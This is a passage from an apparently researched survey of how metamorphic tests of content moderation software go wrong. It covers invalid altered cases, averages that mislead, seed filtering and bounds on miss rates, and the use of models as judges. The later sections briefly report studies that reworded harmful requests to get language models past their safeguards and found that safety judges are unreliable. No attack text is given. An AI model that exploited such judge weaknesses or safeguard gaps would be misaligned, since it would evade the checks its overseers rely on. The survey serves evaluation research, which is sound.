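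The audio clips scored 4.91 for toxicity but 4.29 for how recognisable they were, so the annotators were more certain that the clips were toxic than that they could make them out. Perhaps a single abusive word was audible in clips that were otherwise hard to follow. Or perhaps the annotators had learned to expect toxicity, since every original was toxic. None of the four checks, as the researchers describe them, included harmless items, so an annotator who answered "5" every time without looking would have raised the average without being detected.

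### Why a high average can hide invalid cases

All four teams concluded from their averages that their test cases are toxic. But a tester needs to know the share of cases that are valid, which an average does not provide.

A mean of 4.5 could come from a set in which half the cases score 4 and half score 5. Every case would then be valid. The same mean could come from a set in which one case in eight scores 1 and the rest score 5:

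$$\frac{1 \times 1 + 7 \times 5}{8} = 4.5$$

In that set, 12.5% of the cases are plainly harmless, and each one can cause a false alarm.

The average does set an upper limit. If a share $p$ of the cases scores no higher than $t$, and no case can score above 5, then a mean of $m$ requires

$$p \le \frac{5 - m}{5 - t}$$

A score of 3 is the midpoint of the scale, so a case that scores 3 or less is one that people did not on balance call toxic. With $t = 3$, the upper limit on the share of such cases is about 25% for MTTM and 27% for OASIS. For DUO it is about 41% in English and 36% in Chinese. The true shares are probably well below these limits. For the audio clips the limit is only 4.5%, so their mean of 4.91 is good evidence that most of the sample was valid, provided the annotators were really listening.

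A high average over all the alterations can also hide one that fails completely. OASIS's sample had ten images for each of the 21 alterations, so the overall mean would still have been 4.46 if every image for two alterations had scored 1 and the rest had averaged 4.82. Wang and colleagues give only the overall mean, so readers can't tell how the mirrored images scored, even though mirroring is the alteration the researchers themselves call hard to read.

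The samples also left out some of the more difficult cases. Wang and colleagues write in the OASIS paper that they used one alteration per case partly to keep the cases readable, but they also report error rates for combinations of alterations. Their sample of 210 images included no combinations, and neither did MTTM's sample of 1,100 sentences. DUO's sample included videos that combined two media, such as a picture and speech, but none of the videos that combined picture, text and speech.

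Heavier alteration tends to produce more reported errors. In the MTTM experiments, the error finding rate was clearly higher when the tool altered every target word in a sentence than when it altered half of them. Heavier alteration leaves less for both the software and people to recognise, so the extra errors may include both real misses and false alarms. Without a human check at each level of alteration, the tester can't tell how many are false alarms.

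### What the agreement scores mean

The agreement scores look reassuring. The researchers used Randolph's kappa and describe values of 0.81 to 0.84 as "almost perfect agreement". This measure compares the observed agreement with what people would reach if they chose among the answers at random:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - 1/k}{1 - 1/k}$$

Here $P_o$ is the share of pairs of ratings that agree, and $k$ is the number of possible answers.

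The formula takes no account of how often each answer occurs, which makes it generous when nearly every case gets the same one. Suppose two people sort 100 cases into "toxic" and "harmless". They both call 90 of them toxic. On each of the other ten, one person says "harmless" and the other says "toxic", with each of them saying "harmless" five times. They agree on 90% of the cases, so kappa is

$$\frac{0.9 - 0.5}{1 - 0.5} = 0.8$$

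Yet the two annotators have not agreed on a single harmless case. Krippendorff's alpha, the measure behind most of the previous section's agreement figures for hate speech labels, does account for how often each answer occurs. For these annotators it would be slightly below zero, which means their agreement is no better than chance.

The kappas for the four tools therefore can't be compared with those earlier alphas, and they don't show that annotators agree more on altered cases than on ordinary posts. They show that people mostly gave the same answer. A tester who wants to remove invalid cases needs to know whether people pick out the same ones, and kappa doesn't show that here. It also doesn't rule out the bad scenario from the last section, because agreement would be perfect if everyone gave 1 to the same eighth of the cases and 5 to the rest.

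### Why the sample should come from the reported errors

All four checks sampled from the cases the tool generated. Sampling from the cases the software let through would have been more useful, because invalid cases, like mislabelled seeds, tend to collect there.

In a hypothetical test of 1,000 altered sentences, 950 are still toxic and 50 have become harmless. The software misses 10% of the toxic sentences, which makes 95 real errors. It also correctly lets through 45 of the harmless ones, but the test counts these as misses too. The test therefore reports 140 errors, of which 45, or 32%, are false. Someone who checked a random sample of all the altered sentences would find that about 95% were still toxic, and might conclude that 95% of the reported errors were real.

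The share of reported errors that are false is largest for the best software. If the system missed 90% of the toxic cases, the same test would report 855 real misses and 45 false alarms, so only 5% of the reported errors would be false.

MTAM's results show that this can matter even when the average score is very high. One of the five commercial products had an average error finding rate of 16.7%. If 4.5% of the clips it received were harmless, the most the sample's mean allows, and it let them all through, they would make up about 27% of its reported errors. The real share may be far lower, but the published check can't rule out 27%, whereas checking the reported errors themselves could have.

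Wang and colleagues checked some of DUO's results by hand and write that they saw few false alarms, but they don't give a count. A count would not have needed a bigger budget. If all 20 of OASIS's annotators rated all 210 images, they produced 4,200 toxicity ratings, enough for three people to judge each of 1,400 reported errors as toxic or harmless. Mixing in some cases that the software flagged and some posts known to be harmless would keep the annotators from guessing the expected answer.

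### What checks of reported errors have found

Researchers who test other language software sometimes check whether the reported failures are real. In *Intergenerational Test Generation for Natural Language Processing Applications*, Ji, Feng and colleagues (2023) give the precision of their tool NLPLego, the share of its reported failures that are real. The tool reduces a sentence to its basic structure, then adds back the removed phrases, or variants of them, one at a time. For example, it can add "On May 3" to the start of "Downtown Jacksonville was ravaged by a fire". The phrases come from a real sentence or are chosen to fit it, so the results are likely to stay grammatical.

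Precision was 97.3% when the software answered questions about a passage, 97.5% when it judged whether a text was positive or negative, and 92.7% when it judged whether two texts meant the same thing. The test of that last task reported 261,879 failures, so even at 92.7% precision, about 19,000 of them would have been false alarms.

Cho and colleagues found far more false alarms. Theirs is the study, mentioned earlier, in which about 62% of the violations checked by hand were real faults and the other 38% or so were false alarms. (The introduction calls the figure a "true positive (FP) rate", which is ambiguous, but the results section confirms that it refers to real faults. The paper also gives two totals for the hand-checked violations, 937 in the introduction and 967 in the results.)

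The 62% is the share of real faults in a sample of the violations. Cho and colleagues picked three violations at random for each combination of language model, task and metamorphic relation, so a relation that the models rarely broke counted as much as one they broke often. This gives a fair picture of how the relations behave in general, but a tester who ran all of them and collected every violation could see a higher or lower share of false alarms.

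The researchers also recorded why each false alarm occurred. The most common cause was an alteration that changed too much, as in the question about Chile, or too little when the relation called for a different answer. Comparing the outputs also caused false alarms. In question answering, 31% of the false alarms arose because the comparison program did not recognise two ways of saying "unknown" as equivalent. In a task that asked for the relation between two people or things, 24% arose because more than one answer was right. For example, Charles II was both the son and the successor of Charles I. Only one violation came from a relation that made no sense for the sentence.

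Moderation tests largely avoid the problem of comparing outputs, since the only possible verdicts are "toxic" and "non-toxic". In Cho and colleagues' study, a task with three fixed labels produced no false alarms from comparing outputs, so 38% may be too high a guess for moderation. The study's catalogue of 191 relations includes 11 for content moderation, but Cho and colleagues ran no experiments on that task, so their results don't show how often those alterations remove a sentence's toxicity.

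Cho and colleagues argue that false alarms are inherent in this kind of testing when the material is language. A tester can check a program that squares numbers with the relation $x^2 = (-x)^2$, because changing a number's sign is an exact operation. No exact operation rewords a sentence and keeps its meaning. The false alarm rates they collected from earlier studies range from 0% to 57%, with the highest in machine translation.

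Repeating a test doesn't remove the invalid cases. Language models can give different answers to the same input, so Cho and colleagues ran every failed test nine more times. Among the hand-checked violations, 21% of the real faults failed in all ten runs, compared with 46% of the false alarms caused by the altered input. This makes sense, because repeating a test doesn't repair the altered sentence. A tester who kept only the most consistent failures would therefore keep a larger share of the false alarms than of the real faults. Cho and colleagues suggest scoring the quality of each alteration automatically instead, which other researchers have tried with purpose-built software.

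### Invalid cases in retraining

Invalid cases can do further damage when developers train a model on them. For all four tools, the researchers retrained a moderation model on generated cases. They took cases that had fooled the model, 1,000 for OASIS and 300 for MTTM, labelled them "toxic" and added them to the training data. Afterwards the models made far fewer errors on the tools' own tests.

Retraining the model only on cases that got past it uses the group where invalid cases are concentrated. If the alteration has turned an insult into a harmless sentence, the model learns that the harmless sentence is toxic. This mistake then counts as correct in the next round of testing, because the expected answer for every case is "toxic". The error finding rate can therefore fall because the model has become better at recognising disguised abuse, or because it has become more likely to flag anything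 that looks altered.

Cho and colleagues think that some false alarms matter less when the failures go straight into automated training, since nobody spends time inspecting them. That may hold for many language tasks, but a moderation model that learns to flag harmless posts will remove them from the platform. There is little evidence on whether this happened. MTTM's retrained model was 91.2% accurate on the original test data, compared with 91.5% before retraining. MTAM reports a small drop in accuracy on non-toxic audio after retraining. Invalid training cases could explain that drop, but so could ordinary side effects of retraining. People would have to listen to the clips that the researchers labelled toxic to find out which.

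## Discarding seeds that a classifier calls non-toxic

For all four tools, the researchers used a classifier to filter the original sentences or recordings before testing, and dropped every one that it called non-toxic. The kept share, written $q$ below, is the fraction of the originals that survive the filter. It was less than one third in three of MTTM's eight tests of commercial products.

### What each tool drops

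MTTM has the simplest rule. Before testing a product, Wang and colleagues sent it every original sentence and dropped the ones it called non-toxic. The rest became that product's seeds, so the seeds differed between products. Of the same 1,515 Chinese abuse sentences, 985 became seeds for Baidu's service and 598 for Huawei's.

Wang and colleagues describe the rule for OASIS in almost the same words, but the products in that test moderate images, and the originals are sentences. The paper does not specify whether the products received the originals as text or as pictures of plain text. It also gives no seed counts, so nobody can work out the kept share. (Every error finding rate in its results is an even whole percentage, which would fit 50 cases per alteration. That still leaves open how many originals it took to find 50 seeds.)

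DUO tests image and video services but uses separate text moderation software to filter its seed sentences. If that software calls "[group] are [insult]" non-toxic, DUO discards the image or video made from the same words. Wang and colleagues report counts for Google, Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba, for which 74% to 95% of seed sentences were kept. They give no counts for Amazon or for the two research models, which only classify images and so can't have filtered the sentences themselves.

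The written rule for MTAM doesn't match its reported seed counts. *Metamorphic Testing for Audio Content Moderation Software* reports excluding recordings that all the systems labelled non-toxic. Under that rule, a recording stays in the test if even one system flags it, so every product tested on the same recordings should have the same number of seeds. But the paper lists a separate count for each product. Of 100 English pornographic recordings, 60 remained for the speech-technology company Gladia and 99 for its competitor AssemblyAI.

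The results suggest that the researchers actually filtered the recordings separately for each product, as for MTTM. If both companies had received the same 100 recordings under the written rule, Gladia's test would have included at least 39 that Gladia had missed before anyone altered them. A very mild alteration would hardly have helped Gladia catch them, so its error finding rate should have been close to 40% even for the mildest changes, but it was 0.0% for two of those changes.

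Some of MTAM's seed counts look wrong. The paper lists 33 seeds for Tencent's advertising test, where one alteration has an error finding rate of 7.7%. One miss in 13 cases gives that rate, but no whole number of misses in 33 cases does. The other rates in that column also fit 13 seeds. Tencent's pornography rates fit 33 seeds, although the paper lists 53. The share of seeds kept after filtering is therefore uncertain if it is calculated from these counts.

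### Why testers discard seeds

Wang and colleagues write in the MTTM and OASIS papers that they discard these seeds because they want to find toxic content that can evade moderation. The rule also helps the tester explain a miss.

Suppose a product doesn't recognise a certain insult and lets the plain sentence "[group] are [insult]" through. If it also lets an altered version through, it has failed twice, but nothing suggests that the alteration had any effect. If the product instead flags the plain sentence and misses the altered one, the alteration is the obvious explanation, and the developers know what to work on.

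Discarding seeds that the classifier calls non-toxic makes the error finding rate a good way to compare alterations within one product. In the MTTM experiments, Baidu's text service missed 38.0% of the abuse cases under one alteration and 0.0% under another. Both sets of cases came from the same 985 seeds, so differences between seeds can't explain the gap. Discarding also removes some harmless sentences that a dataset wrongly labels toxic, although the filter misclassifies some sentences too.

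The rule causes trouble when someone reads the error finding rate as the miss rate of the product, or uses it to compare products.

### Misses among items already caught

Suppose a tester sends a system $N$ toxic originals and an altered version of each. Every original then belongs in one of four groups, whose sizes are $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$:

| | System flags the altered version | System misses the altered version |
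|---|---|---|
| System flags the original | $a$ | $b$ |
| System misses the original | $c$ | $d$ |

The filter removes the bottom row. The kept share and the error finding rate are

$$q = \frac{a+b}{N}, \qquad \text{EFR} = \frac{b}{a+b}$$

The EFR is the share of misses among originals that the system had already caught. The miss rate over all the altered sentences is a different fraction:

$$\text{overall miss rate} = \frac{b+d}{N}$$

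The tester can calculate part of it, because $b/N$ equals $q \times \text{EFR}$. But $d$ is unknown, since the tester never altered the dropped originals. It could be as low as zero, if the system caught all their altered versions, or as high as $(1-q)N$, if it missed them all. The overall miss rate therefore lies between two bounds:

$$q \times \text{EFR} \;\le\; \text{overall miss rate} \;\le\; (1-q) + q \times \text{EFR}$$

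The bounds hold for any filter, including a separate program like DUO's, if every seed is toxic and stays toxic when altered, and if each seed produces the same number of test cases. Invalid cases need a separate correction.

MTTM's test of pornography detection in Perspective API, which Wang and colleagues list under Google, shows how far apart the bounds can be. The testers started with 537 sentences, and Perspective API flagged 168 of them, so $q = 168/537 \approx 0.313$. The most effective single alteration had an EFR of 51.6%. The lower bound is

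$$0.313 \times 0.516 \approx 16.1\%$$

and the upper bound is

$$(1 - 0.313) + 0.161 \approx 84.9\%$$

The data are consistent with the product missing about a sixth of all pornographic sentences altered in this way, and also with it missing more than five sixths, so the 51.6% figure does not establish that it misses about half.

The bounds always differ by $1-q$, the share of originals that the filter removed. The table shows the bounds for all eight of MTTM's commercial tests, using the highest EFR for a single alteration in each. Wang and colleagues don't report which product versions they tested, but their paper was published in 2023.

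| Product and content | Originals | Seeds kept | Highest EFR | Bounds on the overall miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, abuse | 1,633 | 1,306 | 83.9% | 67.1% to 87.1% |
| Google, pornography | 537 | 168 | 51.6% | 16.1% to 84.9% |
| Baidu, abuse | 1,515 | 985 | 38.0% | 24.7% to 59.7% |
| Baidu, pornography | 258 | 153 | 42.4% | 25.1% to 65.8% |
| Baidu, advertisements | 1,000 | 280 | 52.2% | 14.6% to 86.6% |
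| Huawei, abuse | 1,515 | 598 | 77.4% | 30.6% to 91.1% |
| Huawei, pornography | 258 | 142 | 49.3% | 27.1% to 72.1% |
| Huawei, advertisements | 1,000 | 288 | 82.5% | 23.8% to 95.0% |

The true figures probably lie in the upper part of these ranges, because a system that misses a plain sentence will usually miss a disguised version of it too. If the system misses altered versions of the dropped originals at least as often as it misses the others, the overall miss rate can't be lower than the EFR. For Google's pornography test, this assumption narrows the range to 51.6%–84.9%.

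The assumption is plausible, but alterations sometimes make a system more likely to call content toxic. *Metamorphic Testing for Audio Content Moderation Software* warns that some of its alterations could lead software to call a harmless recording toxic. The same effect could make a system flag a toxic recording that it had missed before the alteration.

Testers could avoid the uncertainty by also altering the dropped originals and reporting those results separately. Google's pornography test would have needed 369 more cases per alteration and would have produced a single figure instead of a range. The EFR for the kept seeds would stay the same, so testers could still see the effect of each alteration.

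### Two products with an error finding rate of 0.0%

One of MTTM's word-level alterations had no effect on the Chinese products. Baidu and Huawei both had an EFR of 0.0% on abuse, which looks like a perfect result.

But Baidu had already missed 530 of the 1,515 original sentences, and Huawei had missed 917. The filter removed those sentences, so they count neither as errors nor as test cases. If each product also missed the altered versions of the sentences it had missed, the miss rate across all 1,515 would be 35.0% for Baidu and 60.5% for Huawei. This seems likely, because an alteration that never made either product miss a sentence it had caught probably didn't help either catch many it had missed.

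The filter can also raise the EFR of a system that catches more of the original toxic sentences. When a system scores a sentence just above the toxicity threshold, the sentence is kept as a seed, and a small change may then push its score below the threshold. A weaker system that misses the original sentence isn't tested on the altered version, because the filter has already discarded that seed.

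Something like this may have happened in MTTM's tests of English abuse, where both Perspective API and a research model trained on HateXplain started from 1,633 sentences. When Wang and colleagues placed a harmless sentence next to each seed, Perspective API had an EFR of 41.7% and the research model 4.6%. They point out the research models' success on this alteration and suggest that the attention mechanism, which weighs the words of a text against one another, may explain it.

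However, Perspective API had 1,306 seeds and the research model had 659. With one case per seed, Perspective API still flagged about 761 of the altered sentences, while the research model flagged about 629. The research model may also have caught altered versions of some of the 974 sentences its filter removed, so it isn't clear which system would do better on the full set. A reader who saw only the EFRs, which differ by a factor of nine, would not know that the two might be close.

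MTAM's results can be misread in the same way. The average EFRs in the 2025 paper are 16.7% for NextData, 18.3% for AssemblyAI, 35.1% for Baidu, 38.6% for Gladia and 51.1% for Tencent. (The abstract puts "up to" before these figures, but the results section calls them averages, and many individual rates are higher.) NextData has the lowest average, but the paper also reports that NextData's service missed 52 of 100 advertisements before any alteration, and those misses don't affect the 16.7%.

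Wang and colleagues are more careful about comparisons in the DUO paper. They point out that the English and Chinese products received different seeds and test cases, and that even products for the same language do different things.

### The missing control

Discarding these seeds gives the tester a flagged original to compare with each altered case. To attribute a miss to the alteration, the tester must also assume that the system would flag the original again in the same medium as the altered case. The tester could check this by sending each seed again in that medium, unaltered, and counting the misses.

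If the medium stays the same, the control mainly measures how stable the system's verdicts are. Some services may give different answers to the same input, or a vendor may update the software between the filtering and the test. Suppose a service has a 90% chance of flagging each borderline sentence every time it is run. The filter keeps the sentences that the service flags on the first run. On a second run, the service will miss about 10% of those same unaltered sentences. Without a control, the tester would attribute those misses to the alteration.

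This was probably not a serious problem for MTTM. Wang and colleagues left one of their 11 alterations out of the results table because every product and model passed all its cases. Baidu had an EFR of 0.0% in all three categories for another alteration, which inserts unusual characters. The researchers found a Baidu patent for software that removes such characters before it classifies a text. If Baidu's service works this way, it classified almost the same text twice for each of those seeds and flagged it both times, which suggests that its results were stable.

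MTAM also kept the medium the same, because its researchers sent the products recordings in both the filtering step and the test.

OASIS and DUO need a second kind of control because they turn sentences into images or videos. If a service flags a sentence as text but misses a blurred picture of it, the blur may be responsible, or the service may be bad at reading text in pictures and would have missed a clear picture too. A suitable control would show the same sentence in the new medium, in an ordinary font on a plain background. OASIS's results do not include this control.

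They do contain a rough substitute, which is each product's lowest EFR. Every OASIS case is a picture of text with an alteration added. A product that missed, say, 30% of plain pictures would probably miss about 30% or more under every alteration, so its lowest EFR is a rough ceiling on the misses that come from the picture alone. Wang and colleagues tested the latest versions of the five commercial products as of 1 March 2023. For each product and kind of content, at least one alteration had an EFR of 8% or less. Each product also had an EFR of 100% for at least one alteration, and the change from text to picture can explain little of that.

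The missing control could matter a great deal for the research model in the same experiment, because its lowest EFR was 44%. The model consists of a program that reads the text in an image and a classifier that judges the text. If the reading program garbles ordinary printed sentences, a large part of the reported errors has nothing to do with the alterations. Wang and colleagues later retrained both parts on altered images, and the EFR fell to between 4% and 36%, depending on the alteration. Some of that improvement may have come from teaching the reading program to read the images' ordinary text.

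### The closest thing to a control in DUO

DUO has the largest gap between the filter and the test, because it both changes the medium and splits the sentence between media. Either change could cause a miss, and the researchers are mainly interested in the split.

The error finding rates were high. For images, with the latest product versions as of 1 November 2022, Wang and colleagues report these results:

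| Service | Abuse and hate speech | Pornography | Advertisements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 91.7% | 78.8% | not tested |
| Google | not tested | 77.2% | not tested |
| Baidu | 99.6% | 96.5% | 99.8% |
| Tencent | not tested | 76.8% | 99.3% |
| Alibaba | 76.5% | 33.1% | 65.5% |

The two research models had EFRs between 75.3% and 94.1%. For videos, the commercial services' EFRs ranged from 0% to 100%. Tencent's service missed every video in every combination of media the researchers tried, while Baidu's caught all the advertisements that combined printed text with either a picture or speech.

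The kept shares make less difference here than in the MTTM experiments, because the filter removed at most 26 of every 100 seeds. With a kept share of 74%, Alibaba's 76.5% on hateful images implies an overall miss rate between 56.6% and 82.6%, if each seed produced about the same number of images. A text filter dropped the other seeds, and the image service might have caught some of the images they would have produced, so $1-q$ is not a miss rate for the image service.

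A smaller experiment by Wang and colleagues comes close to the missing control. They took 20 seeds for each kind of toxicity and made two videos from each seed. One showed the whole sentence on screen throughout, and in the other a synthetic voice read it aloud. Even though neither video split the sentence between media, the services missed an average of 5.3% of the text-only videos and 15.8% of the audio-only ones.

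Because these are averages, a single product could have done much worse. But if the text figure weights five products equally, even the worst of them must have detected at least 73.5% of the text-only videos:

$$5 \times 94.7 - 4 \times 100 = 73.5$$

Only three of the products analysed audio, and the same calculation for those three gives a minimum of 52.6% for the audio-only videos. Tencent's service, which had an EFR of 100%, must therefore have recognised most of these sentences when they were not split. The change of medium can explain some of its errors, but splitting the sentences seems to explain many more.

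The experiment is still only a partial control. It covers videos but not images, it uses only a sample of the seeds, and the paper gives no results for individual products, so a tester can't subtract the right baseline from each EFR. In a related experiment, the researchers moved the picture and text from the left of the screen to the right. This makes no difference to a viewer, but on average 3.2% of the videos then got past the services. An EFR of a few per cent in a video test may therefore mean very little.

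Wang and colleagues also collected 150 toxic images from the internet, 50 of each kind, and found that the five commercial services detected 97.8% of them on average. This suggests that the services worked, but the images were not made from DUO's seeds, so they can't serve as a baseline for the errors DUO finds. It is also unclear what the average includes, since Google's image service, for example, had no category for hate or advertisements. The OASIS paper reports the same experiment with the same result, although its five products include Microsoft's instead of Amazon's.

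### An audit that counted the plain misses

In *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) audited AutoMod, the tool that screens live chat on the streaming site Twitch, without discarding the items it missed. They collected more than 107,000 comments from four labelled datasets, including ToxiGen and the Social Bias corpus, and set up channels that nobody else could see. One automated account posted the comments, a second recorded those that appeared in the chat, and a third recorded those that AutoMod held back. They sent about 300,000 messages between December 2024 and January 2025.

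AutoMod flagged only 22% of the hateful messages, even at its strictest setting. Shukla and colleagues could measure this only because they kept the messages that AutoMod missed. If they had applied MTTM's rule, they would have discarded those messages first, and AutoMod would have flagged 100% of the remaining plain messages by definition.

Under that rule, a test of altered messages would have kept 22% of its seed messages. If an alteration then had no effect, the test would have reported an EFR of 0.0% for a system whose overall miss rate could be as high as 78%. On the two datasets of implicit hate speech, AutoMod flagged 6.8% of the hateful messages, so a tester who started with 1,000 of them would have kept 68.

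The audit also gives a reason not to treat the upper bound as the true figure. When Shukla and colleagues added slurs to hateful messages that AutoMod had let through, it removed every message. A change to a message can therefore also get it caught. The alterations in moderation tests are meant to hide messages, so they should rarely have this effect, but a tester has to measure how often they do.

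The audit's 22% is also imperfect, because some of the misses may be harmless messages that the datasets, especially ToxiGen, label as hateful. MTTM's filter would have dropped them. But such labelling errors would affect any system tested on the same data, and *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* reports that AutoMod's recall, the share of hateful messages it caught, was poor even compared with that of GPT-2, a language model from 2019.

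Some messages reached neither of the two recording accounts. Most of these contained particular slurs, and Shukla and colleagues suspect that another part of Twitch's system blocked them before they reached AutoMod. These messages count as caught in a test of what viewers see, but not in a test of what AutoMod detects.

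## Checking the generated case with another model

A seed filter runs before the alteration, so it can't detect an alteration that makes the test case harmless. To detect this automatically, a model has to check the finished test case.

A model that checks the generated cases is part of the test oracle. Terragni's group used a language model to decide whether two outputs meant the same thing, and he says the similarity score "effectively becomes part of the oracle". A correct decision by the model can remove a false alarm, but a mistake can discard a real miss or leave a harmless case in the test.

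### Scoring the change in meaning

Huang, He and colleagues (2022), in *AEON*, present a program that compares each altered text with its original. Ordinary similarity measures work poorly here because most of the words are the same in both texts. Deleting "not" from a long sentence barely lowers the score, even though it reverses the meaning. AEON therefore gives extra weight to the places where the texts differ:

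1. It finds every position where the two texts differ.
2. The language model BERT turns each word into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that depends on the surrounding words.
3. Around each change, AEON takes a patch of about five words from both texts and calculates how similar the two patches are.
4. It calculates the similarity of the two whole texts in the same way.
5. It combines the results into one score:

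$$\text{similarity} = 0.1 \times \text{lowest patch} + 0.2 \times \text{average patch} + 0.7 \times \text{whole text}$$

AEON scores naturalness separately. It hides each word of the altered text in turn and uses BERT to estimate how likely that word is in that position. The lowest of these probabilities counts for 60% of the score and the average for 40%.

In one example, a testing tool changed "a powerful, naturally dramatic piece" in a film review to "a terrible, naturally dramatic piece" but kept "positive" as the expected label. AEON gave the pair a similarity score of 0.58, far below the threshold of 0.87 for such reviews, so it would discard the case. The new sentence reads smoothly, and it rightly passed the naturalness check, with a score of 0.22 against a threshold of 0.21.

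To find out how much such a check was needed, Huang and colleagues generated 8,000 cases with four leading tools that replace words. The software under test got 3,262 of them "wrong". Three people judged each of 500 cases drawn from those reported errors, and 44% turned out to be false alarms. (The abstract describes the 44% as a share of all generated cases, but people rated only reported errors. The paper also gives 1,435 as the number of real errors, which is 44% of 3,262 and so looks like the number of false alarms.)

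The raters thought 71% of the 500 cases had changed in meaning. Only 44% had the wrong label, so at least 27% had changed in meaning but still had the right label. A tester who requires unchanged meaning would discard these valid cases.

AEON's scores matched people's ratings of meaning moderately well. Its average AUC was about 0.74, so when one case had kept its meaning and another had not, AEON scored the first higher about three times in four. Its average precision, another measure of how well the scores separate the two groups, was about 0.69. Huang and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.92 with the human ratings. That seems too high for scores that rank about one pair in four wrongly, so they may have calculated it from grouped averages, and the AUC is probably the better guide.

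Keeping only the cases above AEON's thresholds reduced the share of false alarms among reported errors from 44% to 26.2%. The comparison does not include a count of the real errors that AEON also removed.

Huang and colleagues also added generated cases to the training data of a film review classifier. Choosing the cases with the highest AEON scores made the classifier more accurate and harder to fool than choosing cases at random.

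None of this material was toxic, and AEON would need changes before it could check moderation tests. Its naturalness score would penalize disguised spellings, which moderation testers most want to keep. The similarity score might have the same problem, because BERT may produce a very different embedding for a disguised word that people can still read. Embeddings are a rough guide even for ordinary words, since BERT's embeddings for "accept" and "reject" have a similarity of 0.846.

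### Putting hypotheses to a language inference model

Another model can also check directly whether a text has the property that matters. Jin, Wanner and Shvets (2024) did this in *GPT-HATECHECK* for test cases that a language model had written from scratch, so there was no original to compare them with.

Jin and colleagues wanted to improve on HateCheck, an earlier test set built largely from templates such as "I hate [group]." HateCheck divides its cases by purpose. For example, some express hate through a slur or a rhetorical question, and others quote hate to condemn it. The researchers had GPT-3.5 write messages for 24 of these purposes, aimed at seven groups where relevant. These messages were more varied than HateCheck's sentences and read more naturally.

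GPT-3.5 did not always follow the instructions, so Jin and colleagues checked each message with a natural language inference model. This kind of model takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and estimates whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. The message was the premise, and a typical hypothesis was "That contains hate speech."

Most purposes needed several hypotheses. A message meant to insult a group indirectly had to contain derogation, be about the group, and contain no obscene language. A harmless message meant to deny a hateful claim, such as "[group] are not [insult]", first had to contain a negation. The program then deleted the negation and checked that the remaining text was hateful. It kept a message only if the message passed every check.

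This procedure reduced 5,874 messages to 4,731, a cut of 19.5%. Jin and colleagues then recruited people to rate all the unfiltered messages about one of the groups, along with those aimed at no protected group, 951 in total:

| Share of messages that people judged to have | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| the intended label, hateful or not | 91.48% | 92.65% |
| the intended purpose (online workers) | 76.77% | 78.57% |
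| the intended purpose (one expert) | 83.28% | 88.57% |

The online workers hardly agreed with one another about purpose, so the expert's figures are more useful there, though they are one person's opinion.

The filter did little to improve the hate labels because GPT-3.5 had got most of them right to begin with. By these percentages, the filter removed roughly 200 of the 951 messages, and nearly nine in ten of those already had the right label. Some were rightly removed because they didn't serve their purpose, but the expert judged that about two thirds of the removed messages served theirs.

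Jin and colleagues didn't filter generated messages with a hate speech detector, as earlier projects had, because even a strong detector has trouble with some kinds of hate speech and can't tell whether a message serves a particular purpose. A moderation tester could borrow their method by using an inference model to check whether an altered sentence is still about the group and still derogatory. If it is still about the group but no longer derogatory, the alteration has probably destroyed the insult. The inference model would have to work on disguised text, though, and Jin and colleagues left HateCheck's spelling variations out of their set.

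### Asking a language model for a verdict

A general language model can also classify the case. The tester writes a prompt containing the case and a question such as "Is this toxic?", and a program records the model's answer. A model used this way is called a judge.

Many researchers compare their judge model with people before relying on it, and the results often look good. In *SARSteer* (2025), a paper on making models that process audio refuse harmful requests, a judge model and human annotators rated the same 500 responses as safe or unsafe. They agreed on 454, or about 91%.

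Of the judge's 46 mistakes, 43 were safe responses it called unsafe, and only three were unsafe responses it called safe. All 43 safe responses began by refusing and then discussed the topic harmlessly, for instance by explaining why the request was dangerous. The judge apparently reacted to the topic. A judge that does this would be poorly suited to finding invalid moderation cases. If an added sentence turns an insult into a complaint about abuse, the insult is still in the text, so the judge may well call the case toxic and leave it in the test.

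*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports a much less favourable result. It compared the verdicts of four specialised safety judges with more than 6,600 human labels of language models' responses to harmful requests, many of which an automated attack had reworded to get past the models' safeguards. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, where guessing would be right half the time, the judges' overall accuracy was between about 51% and 59%.

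The choice of items explains part of the difference. *A Coin Flip for Safety* used only responses that another judge had already labelled harmful, which removed most of the plain refusals that any judge can recognise. Its figures therefore don't apply to an ordinary mixture of responses. But a moderation tester who uses a judge to check reported errors also has a selected set, because the system under test has already classified every case as non-toxic. A judge's score on ordinary posts doesn't show how well it will do on those cases.

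Using several judges didn't solve the problem. For some kinds of harmful request, the judges were almost unanimous and still disagreed with people. When the other judges were all wrong about a response, the remaining one was right only 17% to 30% of the time. Consistent judgments can therefore be wrong, which limits what follows from *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), because it measured consistency without any correct labels for comparison. It found judges more consistent on explicit harm such as violence than on harmful advice in fields such as finance. If that pattern carries over to hate speech, judges will be most dependable on blatant insults, which testers least need help checking.

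Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, ran a test much like those for moderation software. They took 97 harmful requests, altered them to make 1,836 new ones and sent these to two commercial language models. Automated classifiers flagged 312 cases in which a model had refused the original request but seemed to comply with the altered one. People then checked whether the altered request was still harmful and whether the model had complied. Only 19 cases, or 6.1%, passed both checks.

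In some of the other 293 cases, the classifiers misread the response, while in others the altered request had lost its harmful intent. Real failures were also rare, so false alarms make up a larger share of the reports, as they do in tests of the best moderation software. If each altered request went to each model once, the unconfirmed cases are only about 8% of the runs.

Training a judge model for the task can help. *ORFuzz* (2025) describes a tool that looks for harmless requests that language models wrongly refuse, so it must check that the requests it generates are harmless. Its researchers trained a judge for this and compared its scores with people's ratings of 2,500 requests and responses. On a toxicity scale from 0 to 1, the judge was off by 0.06 on average. Its F1 score for toxicity, which combines precision and recall, was 36.59% higher than the next best model's in a comparison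 that included GPT-4o. The ratings came from the project's own user study, so the judge might do less well on other material.

Checking cases with another model also has practical difficulties. In *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), a judge returned no label for 5% of 6,920 responses, and the researchers counted these as "false". If a moderation tester treated every empty answer as "harmless", the test would lose cases for a reason unrelated to their content. *A Coin Flip for Safety* tested no commercial judges, partly because submitting harmful material often got the researchers' accounts suspended.

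None of these experiments used altered hate speech, so they can't show how often a judge would be wrong in a moderation test. They are still a good reason to measure that error rate before trusting the judge.

### A false result that survived replication

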